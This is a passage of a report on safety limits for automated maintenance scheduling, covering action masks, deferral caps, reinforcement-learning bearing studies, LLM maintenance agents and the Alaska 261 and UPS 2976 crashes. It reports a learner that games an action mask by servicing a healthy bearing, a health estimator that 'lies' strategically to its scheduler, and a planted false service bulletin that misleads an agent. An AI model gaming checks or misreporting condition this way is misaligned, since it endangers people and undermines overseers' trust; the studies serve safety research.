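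Averaging over time has a similar effect. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, limits the chance of cutting off customers either on each day or on average over a year. Its yearly cap of 0.5% of hours would allow 44 hours of cuts in a single cold week, whereas the same percentage applied daily allows about seven minutes a day.

### Blocking and overriding actions

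Software can enforce a hard limit by removing forbidden actions from the scheduler's options. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), a Hitachi study, describes two versions for a group of bearings that share one maintenance crew. The planning program assigns infinite cost to any schedule that includes a failure, so no saving can justify one. The learned scheduler has an action mask that prevents it from choosing to do nothing whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its estimated life left.

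The mask still lets the program choose which bearing to service, so the program could satisfy the rule by servicing a healthy bearing while the worn one kept running. A mask that specified the worn bearing would prevent this.

A run-time override, which computer scientists call a shield, is a separate monitor between the scheduler and the equipment. It replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. Engineers can examine a short override rule line by line, which they cannot do with a neural network, and they can leave it in place when someone retrains the scheduler.

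Masks and overrides both have to act before the last moment. If a hangar takes one aircraft a week and three aircraft reach their limits in the same week, a rule that only forbids passing the limit will ground two of them. To avoid that, the rule has to look ahead and schedule one check two weeks early and another one week early. Lee and colleagues' planner searches 20 steps ahead and signals when it can find no schedule without a failure.

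### A cap on outstanding deferrals

Limits on single items do not limit their sum. Suppose an aircraft carries ten postponed repairs, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure before mechanics get to it. If 0.1% is the limit for one item, every deferral is allowed, yet the chance that at least one of them causes a failure is about 1%. A cap on the total prevents this:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≤ B

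With B at 0.3%, the scheduler can hold three such deferrals and has to clear one before adding a fourth.

Adding up the risks of deferred jobs is better than counting the jobs, because the same delay can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous. In the ship model of Zou and colleagues, a four-year wait for repair made little difference if the inspection fell in the first seven years of a joint's 20-year life, but a large difference if it fell later. The effect also depended on the inspection method. With visual inspection at the best time, the wait raised the chance of failure from about 1.8% to 6.3%.

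The sum can still be misleading when one item protects against the failure of another. If a fire detector and an extinguisher each fail one time in 1,000, independently, both fail one time in a million. If the operator postpones both tests until each device fails one time in 100, a joint failure becomes 100 times as likely. An envelope therefore also needs a list of items that the scheduler may not defer together.

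### Reversion when data are missing

A simple reversion rule for lost sensor data is:

next check due = time of last good reading + strict interval

Suppose continuous monitoring lets an airline check the hypothetical part by hand every 1,000 flight hours instead of every 333, and the data feed then fails. If the sensor was as good at finding defects as a mechanic, its last reading counts as a check, and the airline has 333 flight hours from then, or about 40 days, to inspect the fleet.

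Suspect data are harder to handle than missing data. If engineers discover that the sensors have been wrong for months, the last reliable evidence for each aircraft is its last manual check. If aircraft are spread evenly through the 1,000-hour cycle, 67 in a fleet of 100 have flown more than 333 hours since that check and are all overdue at once. The airline then has to ground two-thirds of its fleet or ask for an exemption. It can reduce that risk by testing a few sensors at a time and keeping some hangar space free.

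### How envelopes fail

Human planners leave a margin by booking checks before the limit. A cost-minimising program uses up that margin because, when the limit is what prevents a longer interval, every hour short of it costs money. The program therefore schedules checks at the limit, so any error in the limit directly affects safety.

If the true warning period is 600 hours, not 1,000, then with checks every 333 hours, 80% of defects get two checks and 20% get only one. The share of defects that every check misses is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.072, or 7.2 failures per 100 million hours. This is about seven times the bound, even though the program stayed within its limit. An engineer who thought 600 hours possible could set the interval at 200 hours, but at $5,000 a check this would raise the cost from $15 to $25 per flight hour.

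Repeated checks may also miss the same defect for the same reason. Ferrari and colleagues list the part's shape, its material, the inspection method, ease of access and the inspector's experience among the influences on detection, and most of these stay the same from one check to the next. Suppose the method can never find 5% of defects, while a single check still finds 80% of all defects. Three checks then miss 5.4% of defects, instead of the 0.8% they would miss if the checks were independent, and the part fails more than five times as often as the bound allows. Extra checks of the same kind cannot bring the failure rate below five per 100 million hours, so the operator would need a different inspection method.

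A sensor that fails by reading "normal" can do similar damage. If a sensor replaces the checks and is dead for long periods that total 2% of its life, about 2% of defects go unnoticed. This alone is twice the bound, and reversion does not help because no data appear to be missing. Because the sensor's failure is hidden, the sensor needs its own check.

Small deferrals also add up. If an operator is allowed to run each interval 10% late and always does, the 333-hour interval becomes 367 hours and the failure rate doubles to 1.7 per 100 million hours. Counting each due date from the previous due date, rather than from the day mechanics did the work, stops the delays from accumulating.

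When checks keep failures rare, the checks can seem unnecessary. NAVAIR warns in its manual that engineers often cannot take the natural failure rate directly from service records, because existing maintenance has already affected the records. In the worked example, the part fails 0.8 times per 100 million hours with checks every 333 hours, and 100 times per 100 million hours without checks. An analyst who mistook the first figure for the natural rate would conclude that the part meets the bound without checks.

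A safety envelope cannot limit a danger that nobody has modelled. In spring 2017, a crew chief found a large crack in a US Air Force T-38 jet's longeron, a main structural member along the fuselage. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, neither full-scale fatigue tests nor computer models had predicted a crack there. The Air Force grounded all its T-38s and inspected them within four days.

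Finally, the scheduler's owner may be able to loosen the limits. Lengthening the interval between checks from 333 to 500 hours would save the fleet of 100 aircraft $1.5 million a year and cause about one extra failure per century, so whoever approved the change would probably never see its effect. The owner can lengthen the interval without changing the bound. If someone raises the assumed detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9, the NAVAIR formula gives two checks instead of three, and the interval becomes 500 hours. If the true rate is still 0.8, the part fails four times per 100 million hours. In a later edition of its manual, NAVAIR tells programmes to ensure that nobody changes maintenance requirements without an updated analysis. This helps only if someone who doesn't benefit from the change reviews the assumptions.

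### Would full pricing make limits unnecessary?

An economist could object that a safety envelope is unnecessary. If the operator had to pay the full cost of a failure, including deaths, the cheapest schedule would already strike the right balance between maintenance cost and risk, and a limit on deferral could only add expense. The worked example partly supports this objection.

| Cost counted for one failure | Cheapest interval | Failures per 100 million hours |
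|---|---|---|
| Under $6 million | Never check | 100 |
| $6–31 million | 1,000 hours | 20 |
| $31–156 million | 500 hours | 4 |
| $156–781 million | 333 hours | 0.8 |
| $781 million–$3.9 billion | 250 hours | 0.16 |

A program that counts a failure as a $1 billion loss schedules checks every 250 hours, more often than the envelope requires. Shortening the interval from 500 hours to the envelope's limit of 333 costs $5 more per flight hour and prevents 3.2 failures per 100 million hours, or $156 million per failure prevented. If the aircraft carries two people, that is $78 million per life saved, and the same money might save many more lives elsewhere.

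The objection holds only if someone sets the right price and makes the operator's program use it. If an airline counts only its shareholders' loss of a few million dollars, the top row of the table applies, and the part fails 125 times as often as it does under the limit. There is also no agreed figure for the full cost. In *An approach to maintenance optimization where safety issues are important*, Vatn and Aven (2010) ask what the value placed on preventing one death means, whether expected deaths are a sufficient measure, and whether the value should be higher for accidents that kill many people at once.

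Another approach is to give bad outcomes extra weight. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (2026) compares schedules that minimise expected cost alone with schedules that also account for CVaR. In some conditions, accounting for CVaR reduces the worst costs with almost no increase in average cost, but in others uncertainty or a shortage of maintenance slots removes the benefit. For very rare failures, CVaR only multiplies the cost of the failure. With a 5% tail, the cost of a failure with a probability below 5% is multiplied by at most 20, so a $3 million loss counts as $60 million and the program checks every 500 hours.

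Where failure kills people, a limit has a practical advantage over pricing because an inspector can confirm from the maintenance records that checks took place every 333 hours, but would struggle to find out what price the operator's software puts on a failure. An operator can also use both. With a 333-hour limit and a failure priced at $1 billion, the program will schedule checks every 250 hours. If somebody later lowers the price to $3 million, the interval will lengthen only to 333 hours.

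## Simulations: what scheduling algorithms do when failure has a price

A program can combine a hard limit with a penalty for failure, but the two lead to very different schedules when used alone. Lee and colleagues compared them on the bearings described above. Their planner does not allow failures, while their two learned schedulers are penalized for each one.

### Six bearings and one repair crew

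The data come from six laboratory bearings that ran until they failed. They lasted between 515 and 2,803 ten-second recording windows, and each window became one step of the simulation. In the simulation, the bearings run side by side for 8,000 steps, so even the longest-lived needs two services to survive. One crew can service one bearing per step, and a serviced bearing is as good as new. A service costs 25, a running bearing costs 1 per step, and each failure adds a penalty that the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000.

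The first learner, DQN (deep Q-learning), estimates the future cost of each action and picks the cheapest. The second, PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the probability of each action directly, in small steps. The table gives the average cost of a run, with the average number of failed bearings in brackets. The last column is calculated from the study's cost formula.

| Penalty per failure | Planner | DQN | PPO | Cost of letting all six fail |
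|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176 (0) | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) | 8,134 |
| 500 | 49,176 (0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) | 10,534 |
| 1,000 | 49,176 (0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) | 13,534 |
| 5,000 | 49,176 (0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) | 37,534 |
| 10,000 | 49,176 (0) | 66,856 (5.7) | 54,780 (1.2) | 67,534 |

The planner had no failures, and its cost was the same at every penalty because it was not allowed to accept a failure. Under DQN, all six bearings failed at every penalty up to 5,000. At 10,000, which is 400 times the cost of a service, nearly all of them still failed.

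PPO was less predictable. It lost more bearings when the penalty was doubled from 500 to 1,000, a change an operator might make to improve safety. At 10,000 it still lost about one bearing per run and cost more than the planner.

These figures come from simulations in which a serviced bearing repeats its earlier life exactly. When the researchers drew each new life at random, the planner still had no failures, but PPO lost 3.8 bearings per run at the highest penalty.

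Another test multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training but still judged the result at the original penalty. DQN again let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000. At 10,000, its failures fell to 4.7 when bearing lives repeated exactly, but all six failed when lives varied. PPO did better in some cases and worse in others.

### Testing the discounting explanation

Lee and colleagues attribute DQN's behaviour mainly to discounting, though they call this explanation plausible rather than proven. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 10,000 that is 515 steps away counts as about 57. Raising the factor to 0.999 barely changed the results, which they attribute to the discounting that remained.

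The paper's table suggests a simpler explanation for the results at penalties up to 5,000. A running bearing costs 1 per step and a failed one costs 0 per step, and the model does not count lost output. The six bearings' lives add up to 7,534 steps, so letting them all fail costs 7,534 plus six penalties. This is exactly what DQN's runs cost in the first four rows of the table. The planner's schedule costs 49,176, almost all of it for keeping six bearings running for 8,000 steps. Letting all six fail would cost the same as the planner's schedule at a penalty of about 6,940.

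The break-even penalty varies by bearing, from about 5,200 for the longest-lived to about 7,800 for the shortest-lived. A penalty of 5,000 is below all of these, so the cheapest schedule was to let every bearing fail. At penalties up to 5,000, DQN was doing what the stated costs rewarded. It failed at its task only at 10,000, where the planner's schedule would have cost 17,680 less.

Discounting also predicts a different mistake, because it leads a program to neglect early prevention but not urgent repairs, as in the greasing example. Just before a bearing fails, the penalty is one step away and counts almost in full. With a factor of 0.99, running the renewed bearing forever counts as only about 100, so a service then is worthwhile for any penalty above about 125. A learner that perfectly minimised its discounted cost would have serviced the bearings just before they failed in every row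 except the first.

How the researchers chose each learner's final version may explain why DQN did not learn to service the bearings. They saved a version every 200 training runs and kept the one with the lowest total undiscounted cost, calculated at the original penalty. At penalties up to 5,000, any saved version that let all six bearings fail would have had a lower cost than any version that serviced them. This would also explain why training with tenfold penalties made no difference in that range. At 10,000 the same procedure favoured servicing, so DQN apparently never produced a saved version that serviced the bearings well. The researchers list other possible causes, including how the learner explored and how often it updated its estimates, but have not separated their effects.

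The cost model leaves out the income from running bearings. If each running bearing had earned just 1.05 per step, slightly more than its running cost, the planner's schedule would have been the cheaper one even with no penalty for failure. Similarly, an airline that counted fuel and maintenance but not fares would find it cheapest to keep its aircraft on the ground. An operator can check for this kind of error before training anything by using its cost formula to calculate the cost of a schedule with no maintenance.

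### What blocking inaction achieved

With the action mask, which forbids inaction when a working bearing is in the last quarter of its life, PPO had no failures at a penalty of 5,000 and between one and about two per run at the other penalties. But its costs were higher than the planner's at every penalty, ranging from about 55,000 to 74,000.

DQN with the mask still lost about five of the six bearings. The reported costs suggest that it used the loophole described earlier. At a penalty of 100 its runs cost 33,703 with five failures. That is exactly the cost of a schedule that services only the longest-lived bearing, 853 times, while the other five wear out:

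5 × 100 + 4,731 + 8,000 + 853 × 24 = 33,703

The first term is the five penalties, and the next two are the running costs of the five lost bearings and the survivor. Each service adds a net 24, because a bearing under repair does not run for that step. The number of services is also consistent with this calculation, because the five shorter-lived bearings spend 850 steps in the last quarter of their lives, when the mask requires a service of some kind, and the survivor needs three more later. So DQN almost certainly satisfied the rule by repeatedly servicing its healthiest bearing.

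The study also included a simple rule that services any bearing in the last quarter of its life. It had no failures but cost 231,336, which by the cost formula means that it serviced a bearing in 7,639 of the 8,000 steps. Applied as described, the rule should need about 65 services and cost about 49,600, less than 1% more than the planner. The much higher reported cost probably comes from a fault in the program rather than from the rule's caution. A hard limit adds little cost in this setting because servicing is a small part of the total. The planner's 49 services made up 2.5% of its costs.

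### Limits of the bearing study

The planner avoided failures partly because the researchers did not allow it to accept them and gave it the exact remaining life of each bearing, which no airline or railway knows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the difference in objectives as deliberate. They trained each learning algorithm from only three random starting points and ran no significance tests, and some of PPO's differences are within the normal spread between those runs.

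Computing time may also limit the planner in practice. One run, which represents 22 hours of bearing time, took about 90 minutes to compute, and the search grows quickly as bearings are added. The trained learners needed about ten seconds. The researchers left formally constrained learning, the method built around a bound on expected harm, for later work.

### Learning under constraints

Other researchers had already tested such methods on a maintenance problem. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine industrial planning tasks with a separate score for broken rules. In one, a plant that separates air into nitrogen and oxygen has three compressors and must meet demand every day for a month. Each day the software sets each compressor's output and decides whether to service it. It can also buy gas from outside. It breaks a rule if it lets a service become overdue,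 services a compressor too early, interrupts a service, runs a compressor that is being serviced, or misses demand.

The researchers ran eight learning methods designed to respect constraints and allowed each an average violation score of 25 per run. Only TRPOLag, which combines small updates with an adjustable penalty for violations, met the limit, with a score of 20. Two others came close, at 26 and 30, and the remaining five scored between about 600 and 11,700. In a second version, where compressors could fail at random up to two days early, the limit was met by both TRPOLag and CPO, which checks the constraint at every update.

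The two methods that scored about 11,460 produced the cheapest schedules, at 274 compared with 1,273 for TRPOLag. They probably saved most of that by leaving demand unmet, since a plant that neither makes nor buys gas has few expenses. One of the two, SACLag, also had the most overdue services. Yet both ranked best on this task when Ramanujam and colleagues compared methods across a range of weights between cost and safety. The researchers note that their scaling can shrink large differences in violations. An operator choosing software from such a ranking could pick one that breaks the rules hundreds of times more than the alternative.

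The violation score adds missed demand to missed maintenance, so it does not measure deferral alone. When a service is overdue and the software has not booked it, the simulator records a violation, stops production and starts the service, so no compressor runs past its limit. The score for overdue services therefore shows how often the software relied on this run-time override. Airlines could record the same figure for their own schedulers, and a rising count would be a sign that the software was more often failing to book services before their limits.

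### Bridges, budgets and the end of the plan

Studies of bridges and other public works often put the hard limit on spending. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) does this, as does *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), in which a learner maintains three bridges for 20 years on a budget renewed every four years. The learner earns a reward for each year in which all three bridges stand, minus a share of what it spends. It cannot exceed the budget, but it can let a bridge fail and lose the later rewards.

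Gross used a checking program to work through all 27,856 situations that the trained learner could reach and calculate the exact probability of failure in the model, rather than estimating it from sample runs. The chance that at least one bridge would fail within 20 years was 3.55%, although a schedule with no failures was possible. Lack of money was not the reason, since the chance that the learner would ever use up its budget was about one in a million.

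Part of the reason was that the simulation ended at year 20. The learner received no penalty for later failures, so maintenance in the last years brought little reward. When Gross altered the learner's input so that it always appeared to be in the last four years, the chance of failure rose to 7.5%. Software that plans only to the end of an aircraft lease could defer maintenance for a similar reason, unless the lease makes the operator pay for wear.

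The learner also weighted the bridges unevenly. When the third bridge was in the worst condition, its rating ranked only sixth among the seven inputs that influenced the learner's decisions. An average reward over thousands of runs would not have revealed this. The deterioration rates are invented and Gross analysed a single trained learner, so the percentages do not apply to real bridges. The checking method is useful more widely, but only for models small enough to search completely.

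Lee and colleagues call for a comparison in which planning and learning methods optimise the same objective. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection of Infrastructure Systems* (2026) sets up such a comparison for inspection scheduling. The task is to decide which vehicle inspects which site, by what route and when, and a failure at one site can spread to others. An exact optimiser and a learned policy are tested with the same costs in the same simulator, so any difference in their results comes from the methods.

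### When the simulated condition is wrong

Most of these programs are given the true condition of every part. In practice they would work from an estimate, and cost can distort the estimate as well as the decision. *A Data-Driven Framework for Optimized System Maintenance* (Kaddah, Politaki and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 batteries with an average life of about 700 charging cycles. The software could replace each battery once in 900 cycles. A failure always cost 1,000, while the price of a replacement ranged from 1 to 2,000. Once a replacement cost as much as a failure, letting the battery fail became the better choice.

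The researchers compared two ways of estimating a battery's health. The usual method trains a model to estimate health accurately, then uses the estimates to find the cheapest maintenance schedule. Their alternative trains the model partly on the cost of the decisions that follow from its estimates. The alternative led to lower costs and fewer failures because the model underestimated a battery's health when the maintenance rule would otherwise have acted too late. But the average error in its health estimates rose from about 1 percentage point to as much as 32.

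Kaddah and colleagues say the adjusted estimate can "lie" strategically to the maintenance rule. They expect it to overstate health where inspections are too frequent, so that the interval lengthens. That would undermine a safety envelope, because a limit on condition works only if the measurement doesn't depend on what the scheduler would save. An operator could use the adjusted estimate to choose dates within the envelope, but would need an unadjusted one to enforce the limit.

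Honcharenko and Solovei, in *A hybrid physical-machine learning framework for predictive inspection scheduling*, give a clearer example of how a simulation can mislead. Their software updates a fixed inspection plan for steel beams, adding inspections where it predicts high risk and deferring them where it predicts low risk. They had no failure records, so they generated beams at random and used engineering formulas to label the ones that needed inspection. One of their two trained models matched these labels perfectly.

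The perfect score shows only that the model learned the formulas, and one of them is unsafe. It calculates a crack's initial growth rate and treats it as constant. Under Paris's law, a crack grows faster as it lengthens. With the growth behaviour used earlier, a crack would have quadrupled in length when the formula shows it doubling, and the beam would have failed before the formula shows it tripling. The model would defer inspections of such beams with complete confidence, and more data from the same formula would not reveal the error.

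Every simulation in this section has the same weakness to some degree. A simulation can show which schedule a program chooses at a given price of failure, but not what price airlines or railways set in their software, or how long a real crack takes to grow. None of these simulations includes a planner who notices a strange maintenance date and changes it.

### Language-model agents

The newest candidates for maintenance planning are agents built on large language models, which take a request in ordinary language and choose which software tools to run. Researchers have mostly tested whether these agents reach the right answer. In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 99 specialist-written problems about aircraft engines, bearings, batteries and other equipment, along with 39 tools for tasks such as estimating remaining life. The best agent solved 80.8% of the problems, and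 most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order or stopping too soon. When agents had to find the relevant data themselves, their success rate fell by 21 percentage points.

How an agent organises its work can matter as much as the model behind it. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) cites results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on a similar set of tasks. The model completed about 65% of the tasks when it chose its tools step by step, but only about 38% when it planned all the steps in advance.

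Newer models can do better on narrow tasks. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Arinez et al., 2026) tested six models in July 2026 on data from a metal-welding machine, with tasks such as finding the point at which its tool was most worn. Their scores ranged from 39% to 100%. Factories may prefer models small enough to run on their own computers, but these perform worse. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) had agents build failure predictors. One such small model scored 14.3, while the weakest of the leading models scored 30.8.

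None of these tests appears to measure whether an agent puts off safety checks to save money. *PHMForge* comes closest, since 20 of its problems concern costs and benefits or safety rules. But Li and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong, so an agent that schedules a check dangerously late gets the same mark as one that schedules it needlessly early. A test of deferral would have to count the two errors separately and measure whether late answers became more common when the agent was under pressure to cut costs.

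The safeguard built in *ConfGuard* (2026) could catch both errors. It is a separate program that calculates how urgent the work is from a part's estimated remaining life, and blocks any request from the agent that does not match. In the paper's example, a planted false service bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance on an engine with between 42 and 98 cycles left. The program rejects the order because the calculated urgency justifies only an inspection. It would also reject a request to postpone urgent work, provided that the estimate of remaining life was sound.

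## Air accidents in which inspections were stretched or never required

Two American crashes, about 25 years apart, killed 103 people after critical joints failed in flight. In both cases people, not software, had decided how often mechanics had to inspect the joint. Neither aircraft was overdue for inspection under its approved schedule, so a scheduling program that treated every approved date as a hard constraint would have let both fly.

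### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the crash to a worn nut in the tail. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how the nut became so worn.

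The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots or the autopilot tilt it to keep the aircraft balanced as its speed and weight change. On the MD-80 family, to which the MD-83 belongs, a motor tilts it by turning a long screw through a nut, an assembly called a jackscrew. No other part does the same job, so if the threads inside the nut wear away, the pilots can lose control of the aircraft's pitch.

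On Flight 261 the screw jammed in the worn nut during the climb, and the crew flew on for more than two hours with the stabilizer stuck. When the trim motor broke the jam, the screw pulled up through the nut and the aircraft dived from 31,050 feet. The pilots recovered, but about ten minutes later the parts still holding the stabilizer broke, and the aircraft entered a second dive from which the pilots could not recover.

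Two routine jobs were meant to prevent this. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow the wear. At longer intervals, they also measured its "end play", the slack between screw and nut, which grows as the threads get thinner. The manufacturer allowed a jackscrew to stay in service with up to 0.040 inch of end play. Alaska lengthened the intervals for both jobs several times.

| | Greasing interval | Wear-check interval |
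|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | 500 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | No change |
| 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | No change |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |
| FAA order after the crash | 650 flight hours | 2,000 flight hours |

### The reasons Alaska gave

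Investigators could not establish what evidence, if any, Alaska had offered for the first three greasing extensions. For the fourth, in 1996, the airline showed its FAA inspector that the manufacturer had lengthened its recommended interval to 3,600 hours, and the inspector accepted Alaska's new interval of 2,550 hours.

The manufacturer's recommended greasing interval had also lengthened. In 1964 its engineers had specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours on the DC-9, the older aircraft from which the MD-80 took its jackscrew. The first planning documents for airlines gave 600 to 900 hours instead. The group that later raised the interval to 3,600 hours, more than ten times the original, did not consider the engineers' figure, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change.

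The wear check became less frequent for a different reason. Alaska did it at every second "C check", a major inspection that combines many jobs, so lengthening the C-check interval also lengthened the wear-check interval. To justify the 1996 change, the airline gave the FAA an analysis of the maintenance histories of five aircraft. Alaska's director of reliability testified that nobody had considered the tasks separately. However, the review did single out two greasing tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, because their records showed problems, and the airline gave them shorter intervals. The jackscrew had no significant history of problems, so its check stayed tied to the C check. But even ten years of records from five aircraft would contain only about 23 wear checks.

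The NTSB objected that a lack of maintenance history should not justify lengthening the interval for a critical task. Scheduling software that groups jobs into packages could lengthen the interval for a critical check in the same way, unless that check has its own limit.

Alaska set the interval in months, which hid a further increase in the flight hours between checks. Threads wear with use, and a limit in months doesn't account for how much the aircraft flies. Alaska's aircraft flew roughly 250 hours a month in 1988 and nearly 320 in 1996. Between those years, the wear-check interval grew by about 3,150 flight hours. Only about 1,000 of those hours came from adding four months to the interval. The other 2,000 or so came from flying the aircraft more, and nobody had to approve them. Alaska was the only American airline at the time that set these intervals in months without a flight-hour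 limit that applied if it was reached first. Its 30-month interval matched the manufacturer's recommendation but amounted to 9,550 flight hours, far more than the recommended 7,000 or 7,200.

### How the two extensions compounded each other

The wear that builds up between two checks equals the wear rate multiplied by the time between them. Poor greasing raises the wear rate. If the rate doubles and the interval between checks also doubles, four times as much metal can wear away before anyone measures it.

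Longer greasing intervals also made each missed job more serious. Missing one greasing left the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,000 hours on the 500-hour schedule, but for about 5,100 hours on the 1996 schedule, which was longer than the wear-check interval of the mid-1980s. Under the old schedule, mechanics would have had to miss about nine greasings in a row to leave a gap that long.

The job was also easy to do badly. Investigators who tried it struggled to get a hand through the access panel, and once inside, the hand blocked their view, so they had to work mainly by feel. One mechanic generally did the greasing and signed it off, and nobody had to inspect the result.

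Mechanics last checked the wear on the accident aircraft in September 1997. They recorded readings of 0.040 inch, exactly at the limit, and 0.033 inch. The next check was not due until March 2000. The aircraft crashed two months before then, after flying nearly 9,000 hours since the last check.

The expected wear rate was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, so the gap between the two readings equaled 7,000 hours of normal wear. At that rate the end play would have grown by only 0.009 inch in the 9,000 hours before the crash. The NTSB calculated that the threads start to slip past each other at about 0.093 inch. To reach that point from 0.040 inch in that time, the nut must have worn at least six times as fast as expected.

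At six times the expected rate, a nut loses about 0.057 inch in 9,550 hours. With another 0.007 inch allowed for measurement error, the earlier formula for a limit on condition would have required mechanics to replace any nut with more than about 0.029 inch of end play. Both 1997 readings exceeded that. With checks every 5,000 hours, the limit would have been 0.056 inch, and both readings would have passed. The permitted end play stayed at 0.040 inch while the interval nearly doubled. But nobody knew the true wear rate in 1997. It may have been more than six times the expected rate, and then even 5,000 hours could have been too long.

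If Alaska Airlines had followed the manufacturer's recommended interval, the aircraft would have had a wear check at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that mechanics could have found the excessive wear then, although it also considered the recommended interval inadequate.

### The findings and the FAA's response

The NTSB found that the probable cause was a loss of pitch control after the nut's threads failed, and that the threads had worn out because Alaska had not greased the jackscrew enough. It listed as contributing factors the two longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of a backup in the aircraft's design to prevent a catastrophe if the threads failed completely.

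In its letter, the NTSB did not find that Alaska had lengthened the intervals to save money. The case is therefore good evidence of intervals being lengthened without technical support, but weaker evidence of cost-driven deferral.

The FAA acted quickly on the jackscrew, ordering in 2000 that it be greased every 650 flight hours and checked for wear every 2,000. The NTSB doubted that 2,000 hours was short enough. On one Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, grit from blasting had got into the grease and worn a nut at 15 times the expected rate. A nut wearing that fast could pass one check with just under 0.040 inch of wear and reach about 0.069 inch by the next. If mechanics missed or botched that check, wear would reach 0.099 inch before the following one, past the point where the threads start to slip. The FAA replied that the nut could safely carry normal flight loads even when worn beyond 0.080 inch,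 and that mechanics might notice metal debris each time they greased the screw.

The NTSB wanted an inspection interval that gave at least two chances to detect excessive wear before it became dangerous, allowing for fast wear and measurement error. It also asked the FAA to require an inspector to sign off on greasing the jackscrew.

Three of the NTSB's recommendations went beyond this aircraft type. It asked the FAA to review all existing intervals for critical parts and correct any lengthened without adequate engineering justification. It asked for an industry-wide study of how manufacturers and airlines set intervals. It also wanted operators to submit technical data for each task before changing its interval, and to get written agreement from both their local FAA inspector and the FAA's certification engineers. The 2000 order did none of this because it covered only jackscrews. A later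 request to lengthen an interval on a different aircraft shows how much such decisions depend on the quality of the data the regulator receives.

### The engine mount on UPS Flight 2976

On November 4, 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane broke away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane rose only briefly before crashing into buildings near the airport, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

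The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and appears not to have published a final report as of early December 2026. In closing remarks at its May 2026 hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said she hoped to have answers by May 2027 at the latest (NTSB, 2026).

An MD-11's wing engines hang from pylons. At the back of each pylon, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a ring called a race. A bolt through the ball connects the pylon to the wing. In the laboratory, investigators found that the race had split in two. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove inside the race and made up about 75% of the broken surface. Both lugs had also broken, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in each.

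In February 2011 Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, sent operators a service letter about four earlier fractures of these races on three aircraft. Boeing had reviewed the problem and concluded that a broken race would not endanger a flight. The letter referred to existing visual checks of the mount, normally made every 60 months, and to a new instruction in the maintenance manual to look for a race sticking out beyond the lugs. Boeing had also designed a bearing without the groove. It recommended fitting one only when the old bearing was no longer serviceable, and even then operators could fit another of the old type.

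The letter was not binding. Flying's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* explains that an operator must obey an FAA airworthiness directive but not a manufacturer's service letter.

UPS scheduled the visual checks every 72 months instead of every 60. The longer interval did not matter for this aircraft, which was last checked in October 2021, because even a 60-month interval would have run until October 2026. The timing of the two types of check may have mattered more. Boeing had told the FAA that mechanics alternated general and detailed checks, so that somebody looked at the mount every 30 months. On this aircraft, mechanics had last done both on the same day. If they had alternated the checks, a mechanic would have looked at the mount again in about April 2024.

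It is unclear whether that mechanic would have seen anything. According to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*, UPS told the NTSB that its records showed no sign that the race had moved, and that testimony at the hearing had established that a race can fail without visible movement. The records also show that the pylon bearings were greased on October 18, 2025, 17 days before the crash, but greasing does not test for cracks.

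### A strict limit on the lugs but not on the bearing

When the MD-11 was new, the pylon's supplier, Rohr, classed the lugs as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft. It did not class the bearing as one, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). The lugs therefore had a mandatory inspection using methods that can find cracks too small to see, while the bearing had only the visual checks. The lug inspection was first due at 19,900 flight cycles, a cycle being one take-off and landing.

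Boeing later asked the FAA to raise the thresholds for 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11, including the lugs. Aviation Week dates the request to 2014, and the Associated Press dates it to 2015. The change moved the first inspection of the lugs from 19,900 to 29,260 cycles. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the purpose was to reduce downtime by letting airlines do more major maintenance tasks at the same time. The FAA approved the request after a month's review without asking for more information.

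Boeing supported its request with a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's original certification, but by then several bearings had already failed in service. Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing, lists five of these failures in AVweb's *Guest Post*, all of which happened well before even the original threshold.

| Flight cycles | Event |
|---|---|
| 6,058 | Broken race and cracked lug, September 2007 |
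| 8,515 | Broken race and bent lug, July 2002 |
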